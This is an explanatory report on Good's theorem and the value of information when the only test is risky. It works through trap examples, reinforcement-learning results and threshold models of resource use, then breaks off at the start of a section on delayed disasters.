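# The value of information when the only informative test may be catastrophic

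## What does Good's theorem say, and what does it assume?

In decision theory, the value of information is the amount by which an agent's expected utility rises if it receives a piece of evidence before it decides. In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that, under certain assumptions, this amount is never negative when the evidence is free. This result, known as Good's theorem, gives a very general reason to investigate before acting.

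Good's theorem applies to evidence that an agent can collect without committing itself to anything, but evidence about some dangers can't be collected that way. A forager with an unfamiliar mushroom and no guidebook can find out whether it is deadly only by eating it. A disaster-warning hypothesis is a hypothesis that a certain untried act causes a catastrophe, and a risky test is one that requires doing that act. Decision theorists, researchers in reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward) and economists of catastrophe have all asked what a rational agent should do when the only available test is risky. This report starts with the ordinary case, where gathering evidence is harmless.

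### The basic terms

Decision theorists represent an agent's uncertainty with probabilities, and how much it values each outcome with numbers called utilities. Pettigrew (2024) gives an example in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*. The weather outside is sunny, windy or rainy, and a person who has not looked gives each a probability of one third. Staying indoors has a utility of 8 whatever the weather. Going out has a utility of 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. An act's expected utility is the average of its utilities in the possible states, weighted by the probability of each state. Going out has an expected utility of (14 + 6 + 1)/3 = 7, which is less than 8, so the person stays in.

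An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to hypotheses before it learns some evidence, and its posterior is the set it gives them afterwards. A Bayesian agent gets from prior to posterior by conditioning, which means ruling out the possibilities that the evidence excludes and scaling up the probabilities of the rest in proportion until they sum to 1. The posterior probability of a hypothesis h after evidence e is P(h | e) = P(h and e) / P(e). If Pettigrew's person learns that there is no rain, the probabilities of sun and wind rise to one half each, the expected utility of going out rises to 10, and the person goes out.

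When an agent acts more than once, we evaluate its policy, a rule that gives its next act for every history of acts and observations. The term has this meaning throughout reinforcement learning, and *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) defines a policy as a mapping from histories to actions. To compare rewards that arrive at different times, the agent usually multiplies each reward by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, once for every period of delay. An agent with a factor near 1 is patient. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 in every period from now on is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

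An agent that does not know which environment it is in cannot simply pick the policy that earns the most there. *ABC Reinforcement Learning* (2013) calls this maximisation "ill-posed". The agent can instead average each policy's results over all the environments it considers possible, weighted by its prior. A policy with the highest average is Bayes-optimal. Because the average depends on the agent's own prior, a Bayes-optimal policy can still turn out badly if that prior was poor.

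Some environments contain a trap, meaning either a low-value state from which the agent cannot recover or the act that leads there. *TW-CRL* (2025), a paper on inferring rewards from observed behaviour, defines a trap state as a non-goal state from which every action leads only to trap states. The agent may get no sign on arrival that the state is bad. In the paper's tasks, trap states carry no penalty, and the agent just never reaches its goal.

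In a simple example, an agent has a safe act that yields a reward of 1 per period and an untried act that yields 1.1 per period if it is harmless. If the untried act is a trap, taking it leaves the agent with 0 in that period and every later one, whatever it does afterward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the safe act is worth 10 in total, and the untried act is worth 11 if harmless and 0 if not. The agent's prior probability of a trap is 0.2. If it has to choose now, the untried act has an expected value of 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.8, so the agent chooses the safe act. It would switch only if the probability of a trap fell below 1/11, or about 9.1 percent.

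Now suppose the agent gets a free and perfectly reliable report on whether the new act is a trap. With probability 0.8 the report is an all-clear, and the agent takes the new act and gets 11. With probability 0.2 it is a warning, and the agent stays with the safe act and gets 10. Before reading the report, the agent's expected total is 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 10 = 10.8. The value of information is 0.8.

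### The theorem and its proof

Good wrote his three-page note to answer a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. Torsell (2024) recounts the puzzle in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Ayer imagined a bet on a horse called Eclipse, whose probability of winning is one figure given only that the champion jockey will ride, and another given that and much more about the race. If probability is a logical relation between statements, both figures are correct, so Ayer asked why a bettor should prefer the one based on more evidence. Good answered that a bettor who uses the extra evidence can expect to do at least as well as one who ignores it.

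Others had reached similar results before Good. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages that Brian Skyrms describes in *The Value of Knowledge*. Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published a closely related argument in 1931. L. J. Savage proved a form of the theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and Good's proof uses Savage's decision theory.

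The proof itself takes a few lines. Write u(a, s) for the utility of act a in state s, and P for the prior. An agent that chooses at once gets the expected utility of its best single act:

maxₐ Σₛ P(s) u(a, s)

An agent that looks first will condition on whatever result e it observes and then take the act that is best by its posterior. Averaged over the possible results, looking first is worth

Σₑ P(e) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) u(a, s)

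The act that the agent would have chosen without looking, a*, is still available after any result e. The agent then picks the act with the highest expected utility under its posterior, so its choice is at least as good as a*. This holds for every e, so it also holds on average over the results. The average of a*'s expected utility over the results equals its expected utility under the prior, because P(e) P(s | e), summed over e, is P(s). The second expression is therefore at least as large as the first, and strictly larger if some result with positive probability would make a* no longer a best act.

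Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to taxation. A government that can give each U.S. state the tax regime that is best for it will secure at least as much net income for its citizens as a government that must pick one regime for the whole country. Each U.S. state corresponds to a possible observation. On their account, looking is beneficial because it lets the agent make their act depend on the answer to a question. In the trap example, there are two acts and two possible reports, so the agent has four policies to choose from.

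| Policy | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Safe act whatever the report | 10 |
| New act whatever the report | 8.8 |
| New act after an all-clear, safe act after a warning | 10.8 |
| Safe act after an all-clear, new act after a warning | 8 |

The top two rows ignore the report, and they are exactly the options the agent would have without it. The report only adds options, which cannot make the best available option worse. This argument relies on the agent being free to ignore the evidence, and *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) relies on the same freedom for cautious agents with no single prior.

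Economists usually prove the same result with a curve. Let p be the probability of a trap, and plot the expected utility of the agent's best act against it. The curve falls from 11 along the line 11(1 − p) until p reaches 1/11, then stays flat at 10. Each act gives a straight line, and the curve is the upper edge of those lines, so it is always convex. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) derives the non-negative value of information from this fact. Evidence moves p up or down, but the agent's average posterior equals its prior, and on a convex curve the average height of the new points is never below the height of the old one. Ramsey's manuscript has a drawing of this. In the example, a perfect report sends p to 0 or 1, where the heights are 11 and 10. At p = 0.2, the straight line between those points is at 10.8 and the curve is at 10, so the report is worth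 0.8. The gap is widest at p = 1/11, where the agent is indifferent between the two acts and the report is worth about 0.91. It shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain either way.

Unreliable reports are worth less, and some are worth nothing. A report that is right nine times in ten, whether or not there is a trap, gives an all-clear with probability 0.74. The chance of a trap is then under 3 percent, so the agent takes the new act, and the report has a value of about 0.52. If the report is right only seven times in ten, an all-clear still leaves the chance of a trap at 9.7 percent, slightly too high for the new act to be worth taking. The agent therefore does the same thing whatever the result, and the report's value is exactly zero.

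Good's theorem concerns what an agent can expect, so true evidence can still mislead. In Pettigrew's example, a person learns that there is no rain and goes out. If the day is windy, they get a utility of 6, when staying in would have given them 8. Looking was still a good prospect beforehand. It gave them a two-thirds chance of switching to an act with an expected utility of 10 and a one-third chance of staying in for 8, which averages 9⅓.

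Hosiasson's argument, as Pettigrew reconstructs it, also yields a stronger result: one free inquiry is never worse in expectation than another if it settles at least everything the other settles. A Bayesian agent therefore never has reason to refuse more free evidence. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) applies the idea to buyers who can inspect information before deciding whether to buy it: if inspection is free, they will want to inspect more and more. The paper paraphrases the theorem as the claim that a Bayesian agent "trusts a more informed version of itself".

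### The assumptions

Good's proof is valid, so whenever an agent does better by not gathering information, at least one of the proof's assumptions must have failed. Skyrms made most of them explicit, and several have nothing to do with danger.

One assumption concerns the form of the evidence. The sum over results e makes sense only if the possible results form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true, and the agent learns which. If the results overlap, their probabilities can add up to more than 1, and the averages for a* no longer recombine into its expected utility under the prior. "Trap" and "no trap" form a partition, but what an agent learns by perception may not. Ahmed and Salow describe a glance at an unmarked clock that narrows the hand's position only to the true number and its two neighbours. If the true number is odd, two of the three candidates are even, and vice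 versa, so a person who looks before betting on odd or even makes the losing bet. *The Value of Biased Information* (Das 2023) describes someone who would mistake a white wall under red light for a red one, and who after looking would swap a sure 0.995 for a bet that was worth only 0.99 beforehand.

The theorem also assumes that the agent is certain it will condition correctly on the evidence and then take the best act, because the maximum inside the second expression stands for a choice the agent has yet to make. Skyrms imagines a prisoner of Khan, the *Star Trek* villain, who has no reason to want the evidence because a "mindworm" is about to make the prisoner condition on the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. A compulsive loser, who conditions correctly but then picks the worst act available, has no reason to want it either.

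Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that ordinary agents are in a milder version of the prisoner's position. The proof requires an agent to be certain that it will condition, and an agent can lack that certainty even if it never in fact fails to condition. Someone who might have a stroke before the evidence comes in should give some probability to mishandling the evidence, and might then rationally turn it down. Neth is right that the guarantee is gone in such cases, but in the trap example it takes a lot of doubt to make refusal rational. Suppose the agent gives probability f to reading the report backwards and following the policy in the bottom row of the table. Looking is then worth 10.8 − 2.8f, which stays above 10 until f reaches about 29 percent.

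The agent must also rank acts by expected utility. Ahmed and Salow show that people with the preferences of the Allais paradox, who avoid risk in a way that expected utility theory forbids, sometimes do better by their own standards to refuse free evidence. Some philosophers take this as a reason to reject such preferences, and others as a reason to doubt that free evidence is always welcome. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld wrote in 2008, in a passage that Neth quotes, that the only theory of rational choice they know that never lets an agent pay to avoid free data is "Bayesian decision theory with a single countably-additive proper prior". *Countably additive* means that the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive possibilities add up as finitely many do, and *proper* means that the total is 1. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the same condition among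 the requirements of Good's theorem. The condition makes a difference only when there are infinitely many possibilities, and the trap example has two.

The proof also uses the same probabilities P(s) for every act, which is valid only if the state of the world does not depend on what the agent does. Evidential decision theorists, who rate an act partly by what it is a sign of, drop this assumption. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put a million dollars in an opaque box only if it foresaw that the agent would leave a second box alone. Skyrms shows that evidential decision theorists would refuse a free peek into the opaque box, because after peeking they would take both boxes, which is a sign that the million is missing. The state can also depend causally on what the agent does. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* points to games, where other players are part of the state of the world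 and may respond to an agent's acts. Looking can itself cause the response. For example, a hostage who glimpses the kidnapper's face has learned something true but is in more danger.

The theorem requires the evidence to be free, and Ahmed and Salow exclude every cost "of money, of time, of opportunity". In the proof, "free" means that the same utilities u(a, s) appear in both expressions. Neth cites Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, who treat the question at length, for the point that a library fee, or just the effort of processing what one reads, makes the utility of outcomes after learning different from what it was before. News that makes the agent miserable would do the same. Evidence that isn't free is still worth having if the agent gains more from it than it gives up, so the agent in the example could give up as much as 0.8 for a perfect report. Waiting can also lower the agent's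 expected total. If the report takes one period to arrive and the agent earns nothing meanwhile, that total is 0.9 × 10.8 = 9.72, and the agent should take the safe act at once without the report. If it can carry on with the safe act while it waits, it expects 1 + 9.72 = 10.72 and should wait.

Finally, the acts and states must be the same after the observation as before it. The comparison requires a* to still be available, and worth the same, once the result is in. Skyrms illustrates the failure with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When the match is needed, Costello is sure it is dry because he lit it earlier to check, which used it up. An agent that tries the new act to see whether it is a trap has the same problem, because if it is, the safe act and its 10 are no longer available.

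## When is it rational to refuse a test that could itself be the disaster?

Good's theorem is about receiving information, but running a test also makes something happen. Pruss (2026), in *Extending Good's Theorem to experiments and not just observations*, shows that this matters even when the test isn't dangerous. Suppose someone is about to bet on a coin that is equally likely to be fair or double-headed. If a bystander offers to say how the previous toss landed, the theorem applies and the bettor should listen. If the bystander offers to toss the coin once more, the theorem doesn't strictly apply, because if the bettor declines, there is no extra toss to know about. The extra toss is still harmless, but Pruss also describes a bet that a car has more than ten gallons of fuel. Starting the car to read the gauge burns some of the fuel, and for some bets that harm outweighs the benefit of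 the reading.

Pruss extends the theorem to experiments by splitting them into two steps, performing the test and learning the result. The main condition is that performing the test without learning the result doesn't change the value of any later choice. (Learning the result must also not change the result or the payoffs.) An unseen coin toss meets this condition, but the trap example does not. Suppose the agent takes the new act for one period without seeing the result, then goes back to the safe act. If the new act is harmless, the agent gets 1.1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.1, and if it is a trap, the agent gets 0. With a 0.2 chance of a trap, that averages 8.08, while the safe act was worth 10 before the test, and performing the test causes this loss whatever the agent learns from it.

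Losing later choices also removes the usual reason for wanting evidence, which is that it gives the agent more plans to choose from. Ye argues in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* that a more informative experiment makes available every plan that a less informative one does, and sometimes more. In the trap example, a perfect report makes it possible for the agent to follow the plan of taking the new act only if it is harmless. A risky test doesn't allow this plan, because the agent has to take the new act to find out whether it is harmful.

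### The formula

Let p be the probability of a trap, and let u, s and d be the values of the new act if it is harmless, the safe act and the disaster. An agent that plays safe gets s. An agent that runs the risky test gets u with probability 1 − p and d with probability p, so its expected gain over playing safe is

(1 − p)u + pd − s = (1 − p)(u − s) − p(s − d)

The first term is the value of a free and perfect report to an agent that would otherwise play safe: the chance of an all-clear times the improvement it allows. The second term is the expected loss from finding out the hard way. Rearranging, the risky test has a positive expected gain only if

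p < (u − s)/(u − d)

In the running example, u = 11, s = 10, d = 0 and p = 0.2.

| What the agent does | If harmless | If a trap | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the safe act without testing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Gets a free report, then chooses | 11 | 10 | 10.8 |
| Runs the risky test | 11 | 0 | 8.8 |

The free report is worth 0.8. The risky test gives the same information but has an expected loss of 2, so it is worth −1.2 and the agent should refuse it. The agent should test only if p is below 1/11.

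An agent that couldn't learn anything would switch to the new act at the same point, because trying the act and adopting it have the same outcome here. If the trial is harmless, the agent carries on with the act, as it would have done without seeing the result, and if the trial is a trap, nothing the agent does afterward makes any difference. So an agent that runs the test at p = 0.05 does so because the gamble already looked good, not for the information.

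Good news can be useful if the test reveals more than whether the act is a trap. Suppose that the new act, if harmless, is equally likely to pay 1.4 or 0.8 per period. The average is still 1.1, but a survivor can now keep the act if it pays 1.4, for a total of 14, or drop it after one period if it pays 0.8, for a total of 0.8 + 9 = 9.8. This raises u to 11.9 and the threshold to 16 percent. At p = 0.2 the agent should still refuse, because the test's expected gain is 0.8 × 1.9 − 2 = −0.48. The value of anything a survivor learns and can act on should be included in u. Learning doesn't raise d, because an agent in a trap can't use the news.

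### Why patience doesn't help

Patient agents usually have more reason to experiment, since they have longer to enjoy what they discover. To see when this holds, suppose a bad trial costs the agent only one period's reward, after which it can return to the safe act. With a discount factor of 0.9, a bad trial then leaves the agent with 0.9 × 10 = 9 instead of 0. Setting d = 9 gives a threshold of 1/(11 − 9), or one half. At p = 0.2, this recoverable test has an expected gain of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the agent should run it.

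| Discount factor | Threshold if a bad trial costs one period | Threshold if a bad trial is a trap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.09 |

When the discount factor rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the gain from a harmless new act grows from 1 to 10, while a recoverable mistake still loses one period's reward. A very patient agent should therefore try almost anything once if all mistakes are recoverable. If the act could be a trap, meaning a mistake the agent can never recover from, the possible loss also grows tenfold, from 10 to 100. The ratio of gain to loss stays the same because both last forever.

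Keller and Rady (2015), in *Breakdowns*, work out the recoverable case for new equipment that may be unreliable. Their example is the lithium-ion aircraft battery. After a series of incidents in which people suspected these batteries of causing fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium batteries for its A350. In the simplest version of the model, a good machine never breaks down and a bad one breaks down at random at an average rate λ, with each breakdown costing h. The familiar machine costs c per unit of time. A single user with discount rate r (low for a patient user) should try the new machine if the probability that it is bad is below

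(r + λ)c / ((rh + c)λ)

With λ = 1, h = 2 and c = 1, this cutoff is 0.67 at a discount rate of 1, 0.92 at 0.1 and 0.99 at 0.01. It approaches 1 as the user becomes more patient.

Keller and Rady express the expected cost of trying the machine as the cost of committing to it for good minus the saving from being able to switch back after a breakdown. A trap removes that saving, so a user who could never switch back should adopt the machine only if the probability that it is bad is below c/(λh), which is 0.5 with these numbers. This threshold does not depend on the discount rate.

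Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that reinforcement learning theory often assumes environments are ergodic, meaning that an agent can get from any state to any other. In such an environment there is no real danger, because the agent can recover from every mistake. An algorithm designed on that assumption may fail catastrophically in environments where it is false.

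A variant of the *bandit problem* shows what happens without the assumption. In the standard version, an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs and learns about an option only by choosing it. Its regret is the reward it loses compared with a policy that knew the environment from the start. A good policy's regret grows more slowly than time, so its average loss per period shrinks towards zero. In *The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022), the process also stops for good if the agent's total reward falls below a set level. No policy can then keep its regret growing more slowly than time in every problem. The best available guarantee is that no other policy does better in one problem without doing worse in another.

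Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv (2024), in *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation*, relax the other standard rule and let an agent study one project while it invests in another, as a government might assess a policy it hasn't adopted. An agent that learns only from the project it invests in may settle on the worse one for good, but an agent that can give even a little attention to the other project ends up with the better one in the long run. They find that separating learning from doing is most valuable when prior beliefs are in the middle range, as a free report is in the trap example. Traps make the separation more valuable. At p = 0.2, a free report is worth only 0.2 more than the recoverable test, which the agent would have run anyway. When the test is risky, the report is worth the full 0.8 because the agent would otherwise learn nothing.

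### Traps that fire only sometimes

Many dangerous acts don't cause a disaster every time. Suppose that the new act, if it is a trap, has a 10 percent chance of causing the disaster on each trial and otherwise pays the usual 1.1. Surviving a trial is then some evidence that the act is harmless. If q is the chance of disaster per trial, the probability of a trap after n survived trials is

p(1 − q)ⁿ / [p(1 − q)ⁿ + 1 − p]

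Starting from p = 0.2, ten survived trials lower this probability to 0.08. Before the first trial, though, the plan to run ten had a p[1 − (1 − q)ⁿ], or 13 percent, chance of ending in disaster. An agent who survives may overlook that risk when judging whether the trials were a good idea. The average posterior still equals the prior: 0.87 × 0.08 + 0.13 × 1 = 0.2. Survival can therefore make the agent more confident only because the plan could have ended in disaster.

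The agent should judge the plan by its expected value before the first trial. If the act is a trap, taking it indefinitely is now worth about 5.2, because the agent collects some rewards before the disaster. Using 5.2 for d raises the threshold to 17 percent. At p = 0.2 the new act is worth 9.84, so the agent should still refuse, though only just. Running ten trials and then returning to the safe act is worth even less, 9.68, because the agent takes on most of the danger and then gives up the reward for surviving. The same ten trials would be worth 0.47 if the agent could run them on a harmless copy before choosing.

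An agent that starts below the threshold never has a reason to stop while it survives, because each trial it survives makes the next one look better. Keller and Rady find the same pattern in their model, where the absence of breakdowns is good news and a user who starts keeps going until the first breakdown. That user then switches back to the old machine, which an agent in a trap can't do.

Patient agents are more cautious about traps of this kind because they weigh a disaster that is probably several periods away almost as heavily as an immediate one. At a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold falls from 17 percent to 9.9 percent.

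These calculations also assume that each trial is an independent draw with the same chance of disaster. Suppose instead that the agent splits its 0.2 probability of a trap evenly between one that fires on one trial in ten and one that can't fire until conditions change, such as when the first winter arrives. Surviving ten trials then lowers the total probability of a trap only to 0.14, and it never falls below 0.11 however many trials the agent survives before winter.

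Software engineers face this problem when they test safety systems. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who wants to be confident that a nuclear reactor's protection software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, but who doubts that the test runs are independent. Under cautious assumptions, a long enough record without failures can eventually reduce the assessor's confidence, because it may suggest that the tests are all checking much the same thing. If the assessor gives some probability to the software having no faults at all, failure-free runs can't reduce that confidence, although doubts about independence can still keep it short of certainty.

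Engineers rely on survival as evidence where a single failure is tolerable. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes a way to roll out a new type of system, such as a self-driving car, that keeps the risk of mishaps acceptable and uses safe operation so far to justify operating on a larger scale. This makes sense for cars because the operator can still take the others off the road after one crash.

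Other tests don't allow a run of lucky trials. Cohen and colleagues report that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be "constantly incurring a huge opportunity cost".

The formula shows why he was right not to jump. Suppose that flying would have made his life a hundred times better, and count death as zero. The threshold is then 99/100, so he should have jumped only if he thought his chance of flying was above 1 percent. The opportunity cost that worried him corresponds to the formula's first term, (1 − p)(u − s). That cost would have been huge if he could fly, but its expected value was tiny. If he put the chance at one in a million, a free and perfect answer to whether he could fly was worth about a ten-thousandth of the value of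 his life, or roughly three days out of eighty years.

### Is this a failure of the theorem or a hidden cost?

Philosophers could describe the risky test as an exception to Good's theorem or just as learning that has a high cost. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* reports the second view as Bayesian lore. On this view, supposed exceptions "involve a hidden cost to learning", and once that cost is identified, the agent simply weighs it against the benefit.

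Wheeler thinks the lore is wrong for reasons other than dangerous tests. One counterexample is a game from a textbook by Martin Osborne, in which a player earns 2 if neither side knows the state of the world. If only she knows it, and her opponent knows that she does, the opponent plays differently and she earns at most 1.5. Another concerns agents that use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Neither is like the trap example, where subtracting the expected loss from the value of the information gives the right answer.

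Skyrms describes a related case in two ways. A "mean demon" has put money in whichever of two boxes she predicts the agent won't choose, so an agent that keeps reconsidering may never choose. He says that treating this reconsideration as free information misapplies Good's theorem, because the agent may not face the same choice afterwards. He also counts the possibility of never deciding as a cost of deliberation.

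Ye warns against defining "cost" too broadly. If it includes anything that could make an agent worse off for gathering evidence, the theorem becomes trivial: evidence is worth gathering unless gathering it makes the agent worse off. Ye instead uses the sense the proof requires, in which a cost-free experiment leaves the utilities of later outcomes unchanged. A risky test fails that condition, so the theorem doesn't apply to it and the test is not a counterexample.

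The hidden-cost view is therefore correct, and an agent that includes the whole of p(s − d) in its calculation will make the right choice. But it is misleading to think of this loss as a fee, because a fee is the same whatever the answer is. The loss from a risky test is 0 if the act is harmless and 10 if it is a trap, so the agent can't know the loss without knowing the answer. People who disagree about the danger will also disagree about the expected loss. If one person puts p at 0.05 and another puts it at 0.2, they will agree on what a laboratory charges for a report, but the first will expect a loss of 0.5 from the risky test and the second a loss of 2.

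Paid reports and risky tests also suit different agents. If a perfect report costs 0.5, the agent in the example should buy it when p is between 5 and 50 percent, where it is unsure what to do. Below that range it is confident enough to take the new act without a report, and above it an all-clear is too unlikely to justify the fee. The agent should run the risky test only if p is below 1/11, and in that case it would have taken the new act anyway.

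The worse the possible disaster, the more a safe test is also worth and the less willing the agent should be to take a risky one. Take an agent with p = 0.05, and suppose that the trap's value drops from 0 to −100. The value of a free report rises from 0.5 to 0.95, because the agent would no longer take the new act without one. The risky test goes from an expected gain of 0.45 to an expected loss of 4.55.

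## Is it better to test a possible danger in small steps?

In the trap example, the agent could only take the new act or not, but many dangerous acts come in degrees. A town can pump a little more water from a reservoir or a lot more. Economists study such choices with models in which a catastrophe follows once some quantity, such as the litres pumped per day, passes an unknown threshold. This threshold is a level of the quantity, not a probability like the cutoff for a single risky test. In the simplest of these models, taking small steps doesn't make the agent any safer.

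### Once or never

*Threatening thresholds?* (Diekert, 2017) uses the example of a freshwater reservoir. Rain refills it every year, but if people draw it down too far, saltwater gets in and spoils it for good. The geology is so complex that nobody knows how far that is. The present level of use has never let saltwater in, so the users know that this level is safe.

Each increase in use is a risky test. If the reservoir survives, the users learn that the new level is safe, but not how close they came to the threshold. Diekert compares this to blowing up a balloon, which will burst at a point nobody can predict. Because the threshold doesn't move, a level that was safe once stays safe, which wouldn't be true of a danger that strikes only some of the time.

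Suppose that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent that uses an amount x gets a reward of x in every period. If x passes the threshold, the agent gets nothing in that period or any later one. The agent already knows that 0.2 is safe, so the threshold lies somewhere between 0.2 and 1. If the agent moves to a higher level x, it survives with probability (1 − x)/0.8, and its expected use per period is

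x(1 − x)/0.8

The agent's expected use is highest at x = 0.5. It survives that step with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so its expected use is 0.625 × 0.5 = 0.3125. Staying put would give it 0.2, so it should take the step, despite a 37.5 percent chance of losing everything.

| Level known to be safe | Best level to move to | Chance of survival | Expected use after the move | Use if the agent stays |
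|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.3125 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.417 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 (stay) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Now suppose the agent goes from 0.2 to 0.35 first, and then from 0.35 to 0.5. It survives the first step with probability 0.65/0.8 = 0.8125 and the second with probability 0.5/0.65 = 0.769. The product is 0.625, the same as its chance of surviving the single step, because an agent that covers the whole distance will cross any threshold between 0.2 and 0.5, however many steps it takes. The only difference is in the first period, when splitting the step lowers the agent's expected use by 0.028, from 0.3125 to 0.8125 × 0.35 = 0.284.

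The careful agent has no reason to stop at 0.35, even though it can. If it survives at 0.35, its best level is still 0.5, and if it doesn't survive, it has nothing left to decide. The information from the first step is therefore worth zero, as it was with the unreliable report that never changed the agent's choice.

The same reasoning rules out every other way of dividing the increase into steps. The agent learns nothing it can act on except that it has survived, so any plan is just a list of levels to use while it survives. If the levels never fall, the expected use in a period spent at level x is x(1 − x)/0.8, whatever the earlier levels were. A plan that raises the level and later lowers it does worse, because the agent takes the risk of the higher level and then gives up the reward. Expected use is highest at 0.5, so the best plan is to use that level in every period, including the first.

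Diekert proves a more general version that covers any utility function in which each extra unit is worth no more than the last. The main condition on the threshold is that the danger of the next small increase, given survival so far, doesn't fall as use rises. The agent should then experiment once or never. If staying put is best today, it is best forever, because the agent learns nothing by staying and faces the same choice tomorrow. If moving is best, the agent should make the whole move at once, because waiting only delays the benefit.

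Diekert also proves that the best step gets smaller as the safe level rises, because the agent has more to lose and less room to gain. In his words, "the more the decision maker knows, the less she wants to learn". An agent at 0.4 should go only as far as 0.5, with a one-in-six chance of disaster. An agent at 0.6 should not move at all. A step to 0.7 would raise its use by a sixth but would have a one-in-four chance of ending it, so expected use would fall to 0.525.

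How far the agent should go depends partly on its tastes. In Diekert's example, utility is the square root of use, so extra water matters less to an agent that already has plenty. If very patient, such an agent stops at about a third instead of a half. Diekert also lets the agent enjoy one period at the new level before any disaster strikes, which makes impatient agents bolder. His proof that one step is best holds with or without this delay.

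Most of his paper is about several users who share the resource. They can still settle on a single step or none, but the step is usually too big, because each user keeps the whole gain from drawing more water while everyone shares the risk. In the square-root example with a discount factor of 0.8, a single owner would stop experimenting once the safe level reached 0.38, while ten users would stop only at about 0.64. A worse outcome is also always possible, in which each user expects the others to empty the reservoir, so they all empty it at once.

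Diekert acknowledges that few real resources show one increase followed by either collapse or steady use. His result assumes that the disaster is total and permanent, and that the agent can move as far as it likes.

### When small steps are better

People who walk onto a frozen lake with small steps usually expect the ice to creak before it breaks. If a step gave some sign of how near the threshold was, the agent could stop in time, and small steps would make sense. Diekert's model has no such warnings. Even without them, an agent should sometimes go gradually.

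Small steps can be better when a large overshoot does more damage than a small one. Suppose an agent that crosses the threshold also incurs a one-off penalty of twice the amount by which it overshot. If it goes from 0.2 to 0.5 in a single step and crosses, it overshoots by 0.15 on average, so its expected penalty is 0.375 × 0.15 × 2 = 0.1125. Two equal steps leave the chance of crossing unchanged but halve the average overshoot, which cuts the expected penalty to 0.056. This reduction of 0.056 is greater than the 0.028 that the agent loses through delay.

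*Learning and Capacity Expansion under Demand Uncertainty* (Rob, 1991) studies a case of this kind, in which firms enter a new market of unknown size. Each firm's investment is irreversible. If total capacity exceeds demand, the price falls to zero and the excess capacity is wasted, so a bigger overshoot wastes more money. Firms therefore enter in waves, and each wave watches how the one before it did. An earlier version of the model, in *Learning and Capacity Expansion in a New Market Under Uncertainty* (Rob, 1988), covers the case where every market size up to some maximum is equally likely. Each wave then fills a constant fraction of the range still untested. If the discount factor is 0.9 and entry costs as much as five periods' revenue, that fraction is one eleventh.

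In Rob's model, firms learn too slowly because a firm that enters early bears the loss from its own mistake, while later entrants benefit from what it discovers. Water users in Diekert's model usually take steps that are too big, because each user keeps the immediate gain but shares the loss from a mistake with everyone else.

Diekert finds that damage that grows with the overshoot justifies a gradual approach only if the value left after the disaster falls steeply enough as the agent goes further. In one case he studies, crossing the threshold stops a resource from renewing itself, so the agent can only use up what remains. A single owner then takes several steps, and a patient owner covers a smaller part of the total distance in the first step than an impatient one does.

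Agents may also have to test in small steps because they can't change course quickly. *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) simulates climate policy with an unknown tipping point, where the policymaker learns about the threshold by observing how the system responds in each period. The possibility of tipping lowered the optimal peak temperature by up to 0.5°C. Diekert gives two reasons why learning in this model takes several periods. An economy can't adjust its capital instantly or without cost, and the damage is greater the further the economy overshoots the threshold.

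Limiting the size of each step does little for safety by itself. If no step can exceed 0.1, the agent in the uniform example goes from 0.2 to 0.3, 0.4 and then 0.5. This takes longer, but its chance of surviving is still 0.625. In Diekert's square-root example, the limit does make the agent stop at a slightly lower value, because it has more to lose after each safe step. With a discount factor of 0.8, an agent at 0.2 would jump to 0.40 without the limit, but would stop at about 0.39 with it.

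The problem changes more when the agent can undo its mistakes. An agent that moves from 0.2 to 0.5 and crosses the threshold has learned that the threshold lies between those levels. If it can repair the damage, it can go back to 0.2 and try 0.3. *Repeated Experimentation to Learn About a Flow-Pollutant Threshold* (Groeneveld, Springborn and Costello, 2014) analyses a pollutant whose damage a manager can reverse at some cost. Its computations suggest that the best sequence of experiments can cross the same threshold several times. The paper also finds that patient managers experiment more, as patient agents do with any recoverable test. Reversibility is a reason to test repeatedly, but the steps needn't be small.

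### Disasters that arrive late

So far, we have assumed that an agent finds out at once when it crosses the threshold, but real systems can respond more slowly. An ice sheet might pass the point of no return decades before anyone can tell, so an agent that has seen no disaster can't be sure that its present level is safe.

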